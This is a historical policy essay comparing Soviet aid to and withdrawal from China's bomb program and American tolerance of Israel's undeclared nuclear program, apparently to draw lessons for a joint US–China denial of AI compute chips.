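# Superpower tolerance of client states' nuclear programs, and what it implies for a joint US–China denial of AI compute

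## Patrons, clients and the routes to a nuclear weapon

The United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968 and worked to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which were all on friendly terms with Washington, still built them.

These were exceptions to a policy that mostly worked. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as twenty-five more states might have nuclear weapons within a decade. *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021) puts today's total at nine, which no longer includes South Africa because it dismantled its half-dozen weapons.

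In this history, a patron is a powerful state that supplies arms, money or protection, and a client is a weaker state that depends on the patron. An exemption is a patron's decision to spare its client a rule or pressure that it applies to other states. It may be open, such as a legal waiver, or tacit.

*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) summarizes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument about why the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In their account, France and China became harder to manage once they had bombs, and each superpower concluded that an ally's weapon was a problem for the ally's protector too. Most states were willing to go without if others did the same, which left only a few holdouts to coerce. The superpowers colluded partly to share the burden of coercing them and partly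 so that neither could exploit the other's restraint. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian who reviews the argument in the same forum, is unconvinced. He thinks Moscow worried far more about West Germany than about China, and that the two sides came to terms because the Soviet Union had reached strategic parity and each could now destroy the other. Both accounts attribute the cooperation to self-interest, which leaves room for exceptions when a superpower values a particular client more than nonproliferation.

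### Two routes to bomb material

The hard part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the material that explodes, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Most controls on the spread of nuclear weapons therefore apply to the plants that make these materials.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a weapon needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, which is difficult and expensive because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) gives the usual thresholds: 3.5 to 5 percent for a typical power reactor, 20 percent for "highly enriched" uranium, and 90 percent or more for weapons-grade. Operators can reconfigure a commercial plant that makes reactor fuel to produce weapons material. Gas centrifuges, which spread from the 1970s, added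 to this risk. They are cheaper to run than older methods and use less power. The Encyclopedia of Military Science's *Proliferation, Nuclear* notes that they also fit into fairly small buildings that are hard for outsiders to detect.

Plutonium barely exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when neutrons strike uranium fuel, and reactors that use graphite or heavy water are best suited to making it. A research reactor, which supplies neutrons for experiments rather than electricity, can therefore give a client trained staff and used fuel containing plutonium while the program is presented as science. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosive in a research reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water supplied by the United States, both under agreements limiting them to peaceful use. Ordinary power reactors are a smaller worry, though not a negligible one. Their operators must shut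 them down to refuel, and Mark Hibbs, writing in Squassoni's volume, notes that inspectors have never concluded that a state diverted plutonium for an explosive from a safeguarded power reactor.

A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, which can't be used in a bomb until this is done. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it by remote control behind heavy shielding. Reprocessing also had a civil purpose. Planners expected cheap uranium to run short and wanted plutonium as a substitute fuel, a concern that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation calls unfounded. A client that asked for a reprocessing plant could therefore always say it wanted the plant to help produce electricity. A client with an enrichment plant can make bomb material without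 a reactor.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of a bomb cannot be ruled out. Its 2022 safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture and are not minimums. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, according to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* goes further, repeating an earlier argument for cutting both IAEA figures by a factor of about eight, to roughly 1 kg of plutonium or 3 kg of uranium-235. The dispute is partly about money, because halving the plutonium figure would mean about twice as many inspections, as Moore notes, and the agency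 is chronically short of funds.

The IAEA estimates that a state holding plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal could shape it into bomb components in seven to ten days. The state would need one to three months if it started from used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months if it started from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that it has already built and tested everything else. A patron that waits until its client has separated plutonium may have about a week to object. This is why the serious arguments between patrons and clients tend to be about the plants that produce the material rather than about bombs.

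### Safeguards and the treaty

Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors compare a state's records with what they find on site and use seals, surveillance and samples to catch tampering.

The reach of safeguards depends on the type of agreement. Under a comprehensive agreement, they apply to all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare. An item-specific agreement covers only the listed reactor, fuel or equipment, so the same state can run a second plant without inspection. Older item-specific agreements barred only military uses. Since 1975, the year after India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, item-specific agreements have explicitly ruled out nuclear explosives of any kind.

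The NPT made comprehensive safeguards the norm. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive calls Articles I and II the core of the draft. The wording, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, comes to this:

- Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to "any recipient whatsoever". Nor may they assist, encourage or induce a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
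- Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- Under Article III, non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material concerned.

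Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping a weapons program but does not oblige them to stop one, so a superpower that knew of a client's program and did nothing would not obviously be in breach. Similarly, Article III allowed a supplier to sell to a state outside the treaty so long as safeguards covered the material involved, whatever that state was doing elsewhere.

Article IX of the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested a device in 1964. India, Pakistan and Israel could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would require them to give up any nuclear weapons they had built, and none of them has done so. South Africa gave up its weapons and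 joined in 1991.

The superpowers also failed to win every state's support for the treaty. An IAEA record of the 1968 United Nations vote shows both superpowers voting in favor, while Cuba, a Soviet client, voted against and France and India abstained. States that joined kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV, and Article X allows them to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardized their supreme interests.

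Inspectors can also miss things. Iraq, a party to the treaty, hid a large program until around the time of the Gulf War, and the IAEA developed stronger measures for finding what states had not declared only in the 1990s. The treaty contains no penalties. The IAEA describes its role as verification, with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Any further action is up to governments, and the patron's response usually matters most to a client.

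### Four responses to a client's program

A patron can assist the program, tolerate it, tolerate it within limits, or force the client to stop.

Assistance means handing over designs, materials, plants or experts. Soviet technicians helped China in this way until the two governments fell out. There was a strategic case for letting allies have the bomb, though few governments acted on it. *Friendly Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces this case to 1950s debates about "separate centers of decisionmaking". The reasoning was that an adversary has more to worry about when it faces several independent nuclear forces than when it faces one. The French general Pierre Gallois even suggested that Washington should encourage its European allies to acquire nuclear weapons. Since 1970, Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has barred the nuclear powers that are parties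 to it from giving such assistance.

A patron tolerates a client's nuclear program if it knows of the program and chooses not to use the available means of stopping it. This excludes patrons that were unaware of the program and those that tried everything and failed. The political scientist Vipin Narang uses the term "sheltered pursuit" for the client's side of the arrangement, in which a state builds a bomb under the protection of a major power that needs that state for something else. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* gives Israel in the 1960s as his example.

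Tolerance within limits is a bargain, often unwritten, in which the patron stops pressing the client to give up its program and the client agrees not to do the things that would hurt the patron most, such as testing. According to a review of Rabinowitz's *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests*, Washington reached informal understandings like this with Israel, South Africa and Pakistan. Because a test is public, it would have embarrassed an administration that was preaching restraint to everyone else, and it might have pushed the client's neighbors to start their own programs. The bargain can have some effect. South Africa never unveiled its weapons before it decided to scrap them, and Hal Brands, writing alongside Maddux and Macdonald in the 2017 forum, gives American pressure part of the credit. But the Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan* argues that treating those countries'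 weapons as a situation to manage, rather than reverse, weakens the norm for all countries.

To force a client to stop its nuclear program, a patron has to threaten it with a loss it cannot bear. The United States was determined to keep Taiwan, South Korea and West Germany from getting the bomb, and none of them has it.

Scholars disagree about whether the United States tolerated the Israeli, South African and Pakistani nuclear programs. In *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement*, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) argue that Washington tried to stop all three states from getting the bomb and, when that failed, tried to prevent testing and weaponization. They reject the common view that it did little. Julia Macdonald accepts the evidence but doubts that it settles the matter, and asks whether the United States would have gone further if these states had mattered less to it. For instance, it could have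 made the sale of F-4 fighters to Israel conditional on signing the NPT, or imposed heavier sanctions on the others. Her question seems the right one. Protests and demands for inspections show that a patron disliked a program, but whether it tolerated the program depends on what stronger measures it could have taken and didn't.

### The means of pressure

Patrons do not lack for means. *Defending frenemies*, a comparative history of American policy from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush, covers both inducements and coercion toward Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. Often the same good serves for both, since whatever a patron gives it can also threaten to withhold. Each threat has its price, though:

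- Arms sales matter most to a client with enemies nearby. But a client that is short of aircraft and tanks has one more reason to want a bomb, and the seller loses orders and influence.
- Economic and military aid is simple to cut on paper. A patron usually pays it in return for something, such as bases, intelligence or a supply route, and it may lose that along with the program. Washington faced this choice over Pakistan during the Afghan war.
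- Reactor fuel gives the supplier a hold over a client's electricity. The pressure works slowly, because a reactor can run for months on the fuel already in it, and it works badly if someone else will sell. From the 1970s Moscow sold enriched uranium to several American allies.
- Troops on the client's soil are hard to ignore, and so is a threat to bring them home. The patron put them there to deter an attack, however, and a withdrawal would make one more likely.
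- A security guarantee, the promise to defend the client, is probably the strongest means and the hardest to use. It is often the reason the client felt able to go without nuclear weapons. Take it away and that reason goes too, while every other client wonders about its own guarantee.

Most of these threats are more effective before the patron carries them out. Once it has cut off aid or withdrawn its troops, it has less left to threaten, and the client has already suffered much of the penalty for going ahead. A client that knows its patron needs it can therefore bet that the patron will not follow through. Nuti judges that when Cold War strategy conflicted with non-proliferation, both the White House and the Kremlin put strategy first.

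A second supplier weakens pressure further, since a client that loses one patron's arms or fuel may get them from the other. The superpowers could prevent this by cooperating. Cooperation did much less to restrain a client whose own patron preferred to ignore its nuclear program, because the rival superpower had little to withhold from a state it did not supply.

### AI compute

AI compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centers. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Joint denial is an arrangement in which two rival powers both withhold a technology from third parties, and some authors propose that the United States and China apply it to compute. The reasoning resembles the case for controlling enrichment and reprocessing. Few companies can make advanced chips,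 and the largest training runs need a great many of them, so a state that cannot get the chips will struggle to build the most capable systems, whatever its scientists know. If both powers fear such systems in other hands, each has a reason to withhold chips, but neither can do much alone while the other is willing to sell. The comparison is loose in at least one respect, because uranium enriched to 90 percent has few civilian uses, whereas ordinary businesses want to buy the same chips that could train a dangerous model.

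## Soviet help for China's bomb and its withdrawal, 1955–1964

In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China build nuclear weapons, which it did for no other client. It supplied a reactor, trained Chinese scientists, sold equipment for enriching uranium and promised a sample bomb. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then withdrew the help, but the Chinese had already learned enough to carry on alone. They tested a bomb in October 1964.

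### What Moscow gave

*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012) reconstructs this history from Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants. Joseph Stalin had been willing to protect China with Soviet nuclear weapons but not to help it make its own. Mao Zedong asked for that help when Nikita Khrushchev visited China in October 1954. Khrushchev, surprised by the request, told Mao that China should spend its money on the economy and rely on Soviet protection, but he offered a very small research reactor for training and physics.

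Both governments presented the cooperation as peaceful, though Mao never meant it to be. On 15 January 1955 he and other party leaders approved a weapons program at a secret meeting. Two days later Moscow announced nuclear aid for China and several East European countries. The main steps were:

- In January 1955 the two governments agreed to prospect for uranium in China together. Moscow would supply technology and equipment, and China would sell it any ore left over.
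- In April 1955 Moscow agreed to help build a heavy-water research reactor and a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles for physics experiments. It would also supply the fuel and train the staff.
- In March 1956 eleven socialist countries founded a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, where many leading Chinese physicists went to work. China paid a fifth of the cost.
- In August 1956 Moscow agreed to help with further nuclear facilities and laboratories.
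- On 15 October 1957 the two sides signed a defense technology accord, the first to cover nuclear weapons themselves.
- On 29 September 1958 they signed a supplementary agreement that set 1959 or 1960 as the date for finishing the projects.

Shen and Xia say Moscow handed over the reactor on 27 September 1957, but this must be a slip, because they cite a newspaper of 28 September 1958 and say the reactor was completed in June 1958.

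Soviet specialists helped the Chinese obtain a small amount of plutonium from a heavy-water reactor. A team under the physicist Evgeny Vorobyev arrived in May 1957 to teach the Chinese to work with plutonium and enriched uranium. The Institute of Physics in Beijing had about 60 nuclear physicists when he arrived and 6,000 when he left in November 1959, though the later figure probably includes technicians. Chinese officials told their Soviet colleagues more than once that they wanted to learn how to extract material for a bomb, but the Soviet side declined to respond. Until 1957, then, Moscow tolerated a weapons program that its civil aid was helping.

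With the October 1957 accord, Moscow moved from tolerance to assistance. It promised China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. It agreed to sell industrial equipment for enriching uranium and to supply uranium hexafluoride, the compound an enrichment plant processes, so that work could start. It also promised to provide sample missiles, help design a test site and train people to run a test. The Soviet negotiator told Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who led the Chinese delegation, that Moscow had never offered such an agreement before.

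The help had limits even then. Moscow refused to share material on nuclear-powered submarines. Its bomb specialists could lecture only on a 1951 design, each on the part he was responsible for, and Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a newer one. Moscow sent R-2 missiles that the Soviet army had already retired. Nie complained that Moscow wanted China to copy outdated equipment and stay well behind. Chinese researchers whom Shen and Xia cite found that Moscow also held back advanced technology for the enrichment plant, including the barrier that separates uranium isotopes. Khrushchev exaggerated when he later claimed that "we kept no secrets from them."

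### Why Khrushchev agreed

Shen and Xia think Khrushchev helped China in return for Mao's political support. In 1954 he was still fighting for the leadership after Stalin's death. In June 1957 he defeated and expelled a group of rivals, including the former foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov, but he still had many enemies and needed the support of foreign communist parties. On 5 July he sent a senior colleague to China to ask for Mao's views, and Mao backed him. The chief Soviet adviser in China had answered a June request for help with bombs and missiles by saying that he needed instructions from Moscow. On 22 July the adviser told Nie that Moscow was willing.

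The sequence is suggestive but not proof. Shen and Xia say only that they "strongly believe" Khrushchev himself made the decision, to repay Mao. An older account by the historian Victor Gobarev gives more weight to Khrushchev's faith in world revolution and to China's value as an ally. The two motives are compatible, since Mao's support was worth having only because China mattered so much to the socialist bloc. Moscow also gained diplomatic support. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China publicly supported Soviet disarmament proposals until the late 1950s while pushing its own weapons program forward.

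The political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller look beyond the two leaders to the contest between the superpowers. Each headed a hierarchy, meaning a dominant state and the weaker states that followed it, and each could affect how the other treated its followers. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) summarizes their argument in three steps:

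1. Through what they call competitive shaming, Soviet criticism made the United States look bad to states whose loyalty both sides wanted. Washington responded with Atoms for Peace, a program to share civil nuclear technology that would hold its clients and attract new ones.
2. Moscow tried to outbid Washington with a sharing program of its own.
3. Both then saw that nuclear sharing could weaken their hold over their followers, and they worked together to create the IAEA and place safeguards on the aid.

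This fits the aid of 1955 well. Moscow announced it publicly and offered it to several allies at once. Premier Zhou Enlai told Chinese officials that month to publicize it, saying that the Soviet Union used atomic energy to generate electricity while American capitalists wanted it for weapons. Soviet leaders were also aware of the risk. Potter (1985), in *The Soviet Union and Nuclear Proliferation*, mentions a May 1954 document in which Molotov worried that Atoms for Peace might increase the supply of material for bombs, though Potter is unsure whether Molotov meant it or only wanted to obstruct the American plan.

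Colgan and Miller's argument fits the October 1957 accord less well. Moscow could not advertise a promise to give China a bomb, so the promise could not win new followers. It could help keep China loyal, but Moscow had turned down or delayed similar requests for several years. Khrushchev's troubles at home, not the competition with Washington, explain why it gave way in the summer of 1957. The accord also made an exception for China, Moscow's largest ally, when Soviet diplomacy was asking everyone else for restraint. Moscow had proposed a nuclear test ban at the United Nations in January 1957, and the IAEA came into being that July.

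### From the Taiwan Strait to the 1960 withdrawal

Mao alarmed Khrushchev in November 1957 by telling a conference of communist parties that socialism would triumph even if half of mankind died in a nuclear war. But Soviet aid continued, and in April 1958 Khrushchev assured Zhou that the bomb model would come quickly.

Relations worsened in the summer of 1958, when the two governments quarreled over a joint radio station and a joint submarine fleet. Chinese artillery then shelled Jinmen, an offshore island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan, which the United States supported. Mao had not told Moscow about the operation beforehand, but Khrushchev twice publicly promised China nuclear protection, and so accepted part of the risk that the shelling would lead to war. According to the Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, Khrushchev stopped the nuclear aid because he feared that China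 would drag the Soviet Union into a conflict with the West.

A smaller dispute made things worse. During the crisis, an American-made Sidewinder air-to-air missile landed in China without exploding, and Soviet officials asked to examine it. The Chinese stalled for months, and when they handed it over, a key part of the guidance system was missing.

Moscow now stalled in turn. It asked the Chinese to build a secure storeroom for the bomb model, found the storeroom inadequate, and approved it after they improved the security. According to one Russian account, guards watched the loaded railcars day and night for about half a year while officials waited for an order to send them.

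The refusal finally came in the CPSU Central Committee's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), dated 20 June, which a Soviet diplomat gave to Zhou on 26 June. The Central Committee wrote that Moscow was close to a test-ban agreement with Washington and London, and that Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned Moscow was giving China a sample weapon and design data. The letter did not mention Taiwan. The Central Committee promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would defend the whole socialist camp, and put off a decision on the sample for about two years.

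The Central Committee withheld the sample and the design data, but it offered to concentrate Soviet experts on building up China's nuclear industry, "including the production of fissionable material", and acknowledged that this industry would be the basis for weapons. Moscow was therefore still offering to help with the material, which is harder to produce than the parts of the bomb it was holding back. The historian Austin Jersild, introducing a set of Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, calls the refusal the formal abrogation of the agreement on military technology, but the text is narrower than that. Shen and Xia read the refusal as a warning to Mao, and they point out that Moscow approved sending more defense specialists to China that September.

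The warning failed. After Soviet and Chinese leaders argued heatedly in October 1959, Moscow delayed or declined Chinese requests for nuclear help, and in March 1960 the Soviet party tightened the secrecy rules for scientists working abroad. It recalled its experts from China's Institute of Atomic Energy in June. Five specialists who were installing equipment at the enrichment plant in Lanzhou left on 8 July, and the last nuclear advisers had left by 23 August, taking important blueprints with them.

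They left as part of a withdrawal of about 1,500 Soviet specialists of all kinds. In *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party* (1960), Khrushchev told the East German leadership that Chinese officials were pressing political propaganda on the specialists and rejecting their technical advice. He did not mention the bomb. He wanted East Germany's support, so his account probably leaves out a good deal.

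The withdrawal hurt China's nuclear program. Of the 30 nuclear industrial projects that Moscow had promised to help build, only nine were complete in September 1960, and another nine shut down because Soviet equipment and materials never came. The Chinese code-named their first bomb project 596, for June 1959, the month of the Soviet refusal.

China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964. It used highly enriched uranium, which surprised American analysts, who had expected plutonium. The choice makes sense given the Soviet help China had received. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, report that the Soviet Union delivered none of the key components for a planned plutonium complex, but that its technicians had been fitting out the enrichment plant until July 1960.

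Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested in 1964 without Soviet aid. They quote a Soviet embassy official, Aleksei Brezhnev, who thought Moscow's refusal to supply the sample bomb was a blunder because it came too late to stop the program and left Moscow with no leverage. He seems to have been right, because once the advisers had gone, Moscow had no say in what China did with its knowledge, some of which China later passed to Pakistan.

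### Kennedy's approach to Moscow

The break between Moscow and Beijing made US officials hope that the Soviets would join them in an effort against the Chinese program. Kennedy raised the subject with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961. Khrushchev showed no interest, and Burr and Richelson judge that he had not yet accepted that the split with China was permanent.

Kennedy's officials returned to the idea in 1963. In January Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, wrote to the president about working with Moscow to compel China to stop, according to the National Security Archive (2001). At a White House meeting on the test-ban talks in June, officials touched on the possibility of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the phrase in his diary, but the State Department's published record omits the passage,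 according to the National Security Archive's *The possibility of an accidental drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014).

Harriman went to Moscow in July to negotiate the test ban, with instructions from Kennedy to sound out Khrushchev about China. He and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev on 15 July. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting records that Khrushchev refused any inspections. The negotiators turned to a partial ban that did not require them. Khrushchev also rebuffed the American overtures on China.

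Kennedy's intentions are uncertain. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed the discussions of force as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". That is hard to accept, because documents that Burr and Richelson found show that officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed a commando raid with the government on Taiwan. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, recalled that Kennedy had mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the facilities, or having the Soviet Union do it. Some historians still doubt that he was pressing Khrushchev for a military strike in particular.

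Foster also said that Kennedy was ready to give up the multilateral force in exchange for Soviet help. The force was a planned NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles, meant to satisfy West German and other European complaints about exclusive American control. If Kennedy made the offer, it was a serious one, because Moscow badly wanted to keep West Germany away from nuclear weapons.

Khrushchev refused even though he appears to have opposed a Chinese bomb. In September 1963 the State Department's intelligence chief, Hughes (1963), judged in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* that the Soviet leadership was clearly against it. Khrushchev more likely refused because of the political damage a strike would do him. He had given China nuclear aid partly to secure his standing among communist parties, and he would have lost much of that standing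 by joining the United States in an attack on the largest communist country. Both governments would have benefited from a strike, but most of the political damage would have fallen on Moscow.

The Soviet Union was still unresponsive in 1964, when American intelligence concluded that a test was near. President Lyndon Johnson faced an election and did not want a confrontation. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, had already argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia, and that acting without Moscow would have serious consequences for the United States. Both superpowers opposed the Chinese program, but neither used force against it.

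### What Moscow changed, and why

Potter dates a strict Soviet policy on nuclear exports from 1958. As the policy developed, Moscow sold its clients light-water power reactors, which use ordinary water rather than heavy water or graphite. It generally required clients to return the used fuel, and it did not build enrichment or reprocessing plants for them.

Together the rules closed both routes to a bomb. Clients depended on Moscow for enriched fuel, and they had to return the used fuel, with any plutonium in it, to the Soviet Union. China, by contrast, had received a heavy-water reactor, enrichment equipment and training in handling plutonium. The rules still had gaps. Soviet officials told American officials that requiring clients to return fuel was general policy, but by 1985 they had not confirmed that it would apply to Cuba.

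The rules correspond to the mistakes, which suggests that Moscow learned from its experience with China. Potter dates the new policy to 1958 and notes that the Taiwan Strait crisis that year sharpened Soviet fears of Chinese nuclear weapons. But Moscow signed its supplementary agreement with China in September 1958, after the shelling had begun, and was still offering to help produce fissionable material in June 1959. If the policy was strict from 1958, it did not at first apply to China.

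The other candidate is West Germany. *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (Timerbaev, 1999) reports that in the talks that produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Soviet side insisted on banning transfers of nuclear weapons to groups of states as well as to single states. It wanted to block the multilateral force, which might have given West Germany a share in NATO's weapons. Serious negotiation began in 1966, once the United States started to give ground on that force. This supports Nuti's view that West Germany worried Soviet leaders far more than China did, at least where the treaty is concerned.

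Fear of West Germany probably did more than the experience with China to bring Moscow to the treaty, but it explains the Soviet export rules less well. A treaty that kept the bomb from West Germany did not require Moscow to collect used fuel from its own allies. The two are indirectly linked, since Moscow could hardly demand that Washington restrain its clients while Soviet clients were stockpiling plutonium. But the details of the rules look like a response to what had gone wrong in China, which probably did more to shape what Moscow would sell.

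The Soviet Union was already cautious about sharing nuclear secrets. Stalin had refused to share them with any ally, and in 1954 Khrushchev was at first inclined to do the same. But Moscow's view of civil aid seems to have changed. In 1955 Soviet leaders treated a research reactor and a training program as a safe substitute for weapons help, and within a decade China had used them to start a weapons program.

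## Israel's undeclared bomb and American acceptance, 1960–1979

Israel got its reactor from France, so the United States had to decide how hard to press a friendly state to stop, whereas the Soviet Union had to decide whether to withdraw its own help from China. Kennedy pressed fairly hard and Johnson less so. Nixon stopped pressing in 1969, apparently on the understanding that Israel would neither test a weapon nor admit to having one. Scholars call this practice opacity.

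### Dimona and the American visits

Israel began building a nuclear site near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. According to *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006), the United States did not work out what the site was for until December 1960. Months later the CIA estimated that Israel could produce nuclear weapons within the decade. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, told his parliament that the reactor was for peaceful research. But it was a heavy-water reactor, like the one Moscow supplied to China, and the French were also helping Israel build an underground reprocessing plant.

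American officials could see why Israel might want a bomb. It was a small country with no American security guarantee, and Moscow was arming its larger enemies. Cohen and Burr ask how Washington could deny Israel a deterrent of its own while refusing to guarantee its borders. Israel also had strong support among American voters. But officials worried that if they could not stop a country as small as Israel, they would struggle to persuade West Germany to forgo nuclear weapons.

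In an order of 26 March 1963, printed in the Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, Kennedy told officials to take "every feasible measure" to improve intelligence on Israel's nuclear program and asked for a prompt and thorough inspection of the Dimona reactor. American scientists had already visited it in 1961 and 1962, but the second visit lasted only about forty minutes.

On 18 May Kennedy wrote to Ben-Gurion that American support would be in serious jeopardy if Washington could not get reliable information about Israel's nuclear work. Ben-Gurion offered one visit a year. Kennedy replied in June that he wanted two, with access to every part of the site and enough time to examine it. Ben-Gurion resigned before the letter reached him, citing personal reasons, and in early July Kennedy sent much the same demands to his successor, Levi Eshkol. Eshkol agreed in August to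 regular visits but did not commit to two a year.

No later president seems to have threatened Israel so directly over Dimona. But Kennedy attached the threat to a demand for information rather than a halt to the work, so Israel could let Americans see the reactor and keep building the parts they did not see.

The regular visits began in January 1964, after Kennedy's death, and continued about once a year until 1969. Johnson wanted to head off an arms race by telling Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, that the site appeared peaceful. According to the Jewish Virtual Library, Eshkol thought it much better to leave Nasser uncertain, and agreed only when he went to Washington in June 1964.

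The American visitors to Dimona found no proof of a weapons program. They usually had a single day, and their hosts decided what they saw. They never found the reprocessing plant, which Mordechai Vanunu, a former Dimona technician, described to a British newspaper in 1986. After the visit of July 1969, the American team reported that Israeli restrictions had ruled out a "full examination". Documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) show that some of the team also blamed their own government, which they thought was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort".

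They were probably right, because a team that found the plant would have forced the president either to confront Israel or to explain why he had not, and neither Johnson nor Nixon wanted to do either. Israel also used the visits to defend its program. When American officials complained about it in July 1969, Israel's ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, replied that no other ally gave the United States such a close look at its nuclear work, and that everything seemed to be going as agreed.

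### What "introduce" meant

On 10 March 1965 Israel promised in a written memorandum that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Arab–Israeli area. Shimon Peres, then deputy defense minister, had said something similar to Kennedy two years earlier. The memorandum was part of an arms deal. Washington wanted to sell tanks to Jordan without opposition from Israel's supporters, so it agreed to sell tanks to Israel as well.

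Neither government defined "introduce", which suited both for a while. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel could build a bomb by late 1966 and had decided not to test one. The National Security Archive dates Israel's first device to 1967. Yet at the end of 1967 the State Department's Near East bureau still held that Israel had not started a weapons program. Thomas Hughes, the department's intelligence chief at the time, later told Cohen and Burr that some intelligence officials had thought this view politically biased.

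The undefined pledge became a problem in 1968, when the NPT opened for signature and Israel, which had not signed, wanted to buy F-4 Phantom jets. The State and Defense Departments recommended that Johnson sell the jets only if Israel halted its nuclear and missile programs, but Johnson refused to impose that condition. Julia Macdonald asks whether Washington could have made the sale conditional, and its own officials had proposed something very close to that.

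Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense who negotiated the sale, still tried to link it to the treaty and to agree on what "introducing" nuclear weapons meant. *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (Burr and Cohen 2014) describes his talks with Rabin that November. Rabin said, in what he called a personal view based on his military experience, that a state introduces nuclear weapons when it tests one or publicly acknowledges having one. Warnke said that a state does so as soon as it has all the physical components.

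Rabin reasoned that countries acquire nuclear weapons to deter their enemies, and a secret weapon can't do that. This is a fair point about deterrence, but his definition would have let Israel build any number of bombs as long as it kept quiet about them. Warnke told Rabin that the United States had learned "facts" about the program that came as a "surprise and shock to us". The US government still withholds those facts. Years later, Warnke told Cohen that when he heard Rabin's definition, he realized Israel already had the bomb.

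Johnson told Warnke to drop the matter, so each government kept its own definition. In the letters that completed the sale, Israel repeated its pledge and promised not to use American aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Warnke wrote back that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would count as introducing them. He added that if Israel broke its pledge, that would be one of the "unusual and compelling circumstances" in which the United States could cancel the contract. Nixon therefore took office in January 1969 with a written right to withhold the jets, none of which Israel had yet received.

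### The 1969 review

Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had little enthusiasm for the NPT. In February the White House told government agencies not to press other countries to sign it. Morton Halperin, who worked for Kissinger, remembers him saying that any country with serious security problems would try to get the bomb and that the United States should not interfere.

Most senior officials disagreed, at least about Israel. On 15 February Warnke, who had stayed on from the Johnson administration, urged the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, to make a sustained effort to persuade Israel to stop. Laird took up the cause. In March his department reported that Israel was trying to buy high-speed computers for weapons work, although the secretary of state, William Rogers, doubted that the computers would speed up the work much. In April Joseph Sisco, the senior State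 Department official for the Middle East, warned that Israel might adopt a "last wire" approach, preparing every component but leaving the final assembly and testing undone.

On 11 April Kissinger ordered a study of the problem, National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40). He restricted it to a handful of officials and left out the arms control agency and the Atomic Energy Commission, which conducted the visits to Dimona. The State and Defense Departments finished the study at the end of May. In 2014 the government released Kissinger's order in full but still withheld parts of the study, including some on Israel's capabilities and intentions. The same file contains Richardson (1969), *Israel's Nuclear Program*, in which Under Secretary of State Elliot Richardson told Nixon how Israel eventually replied.

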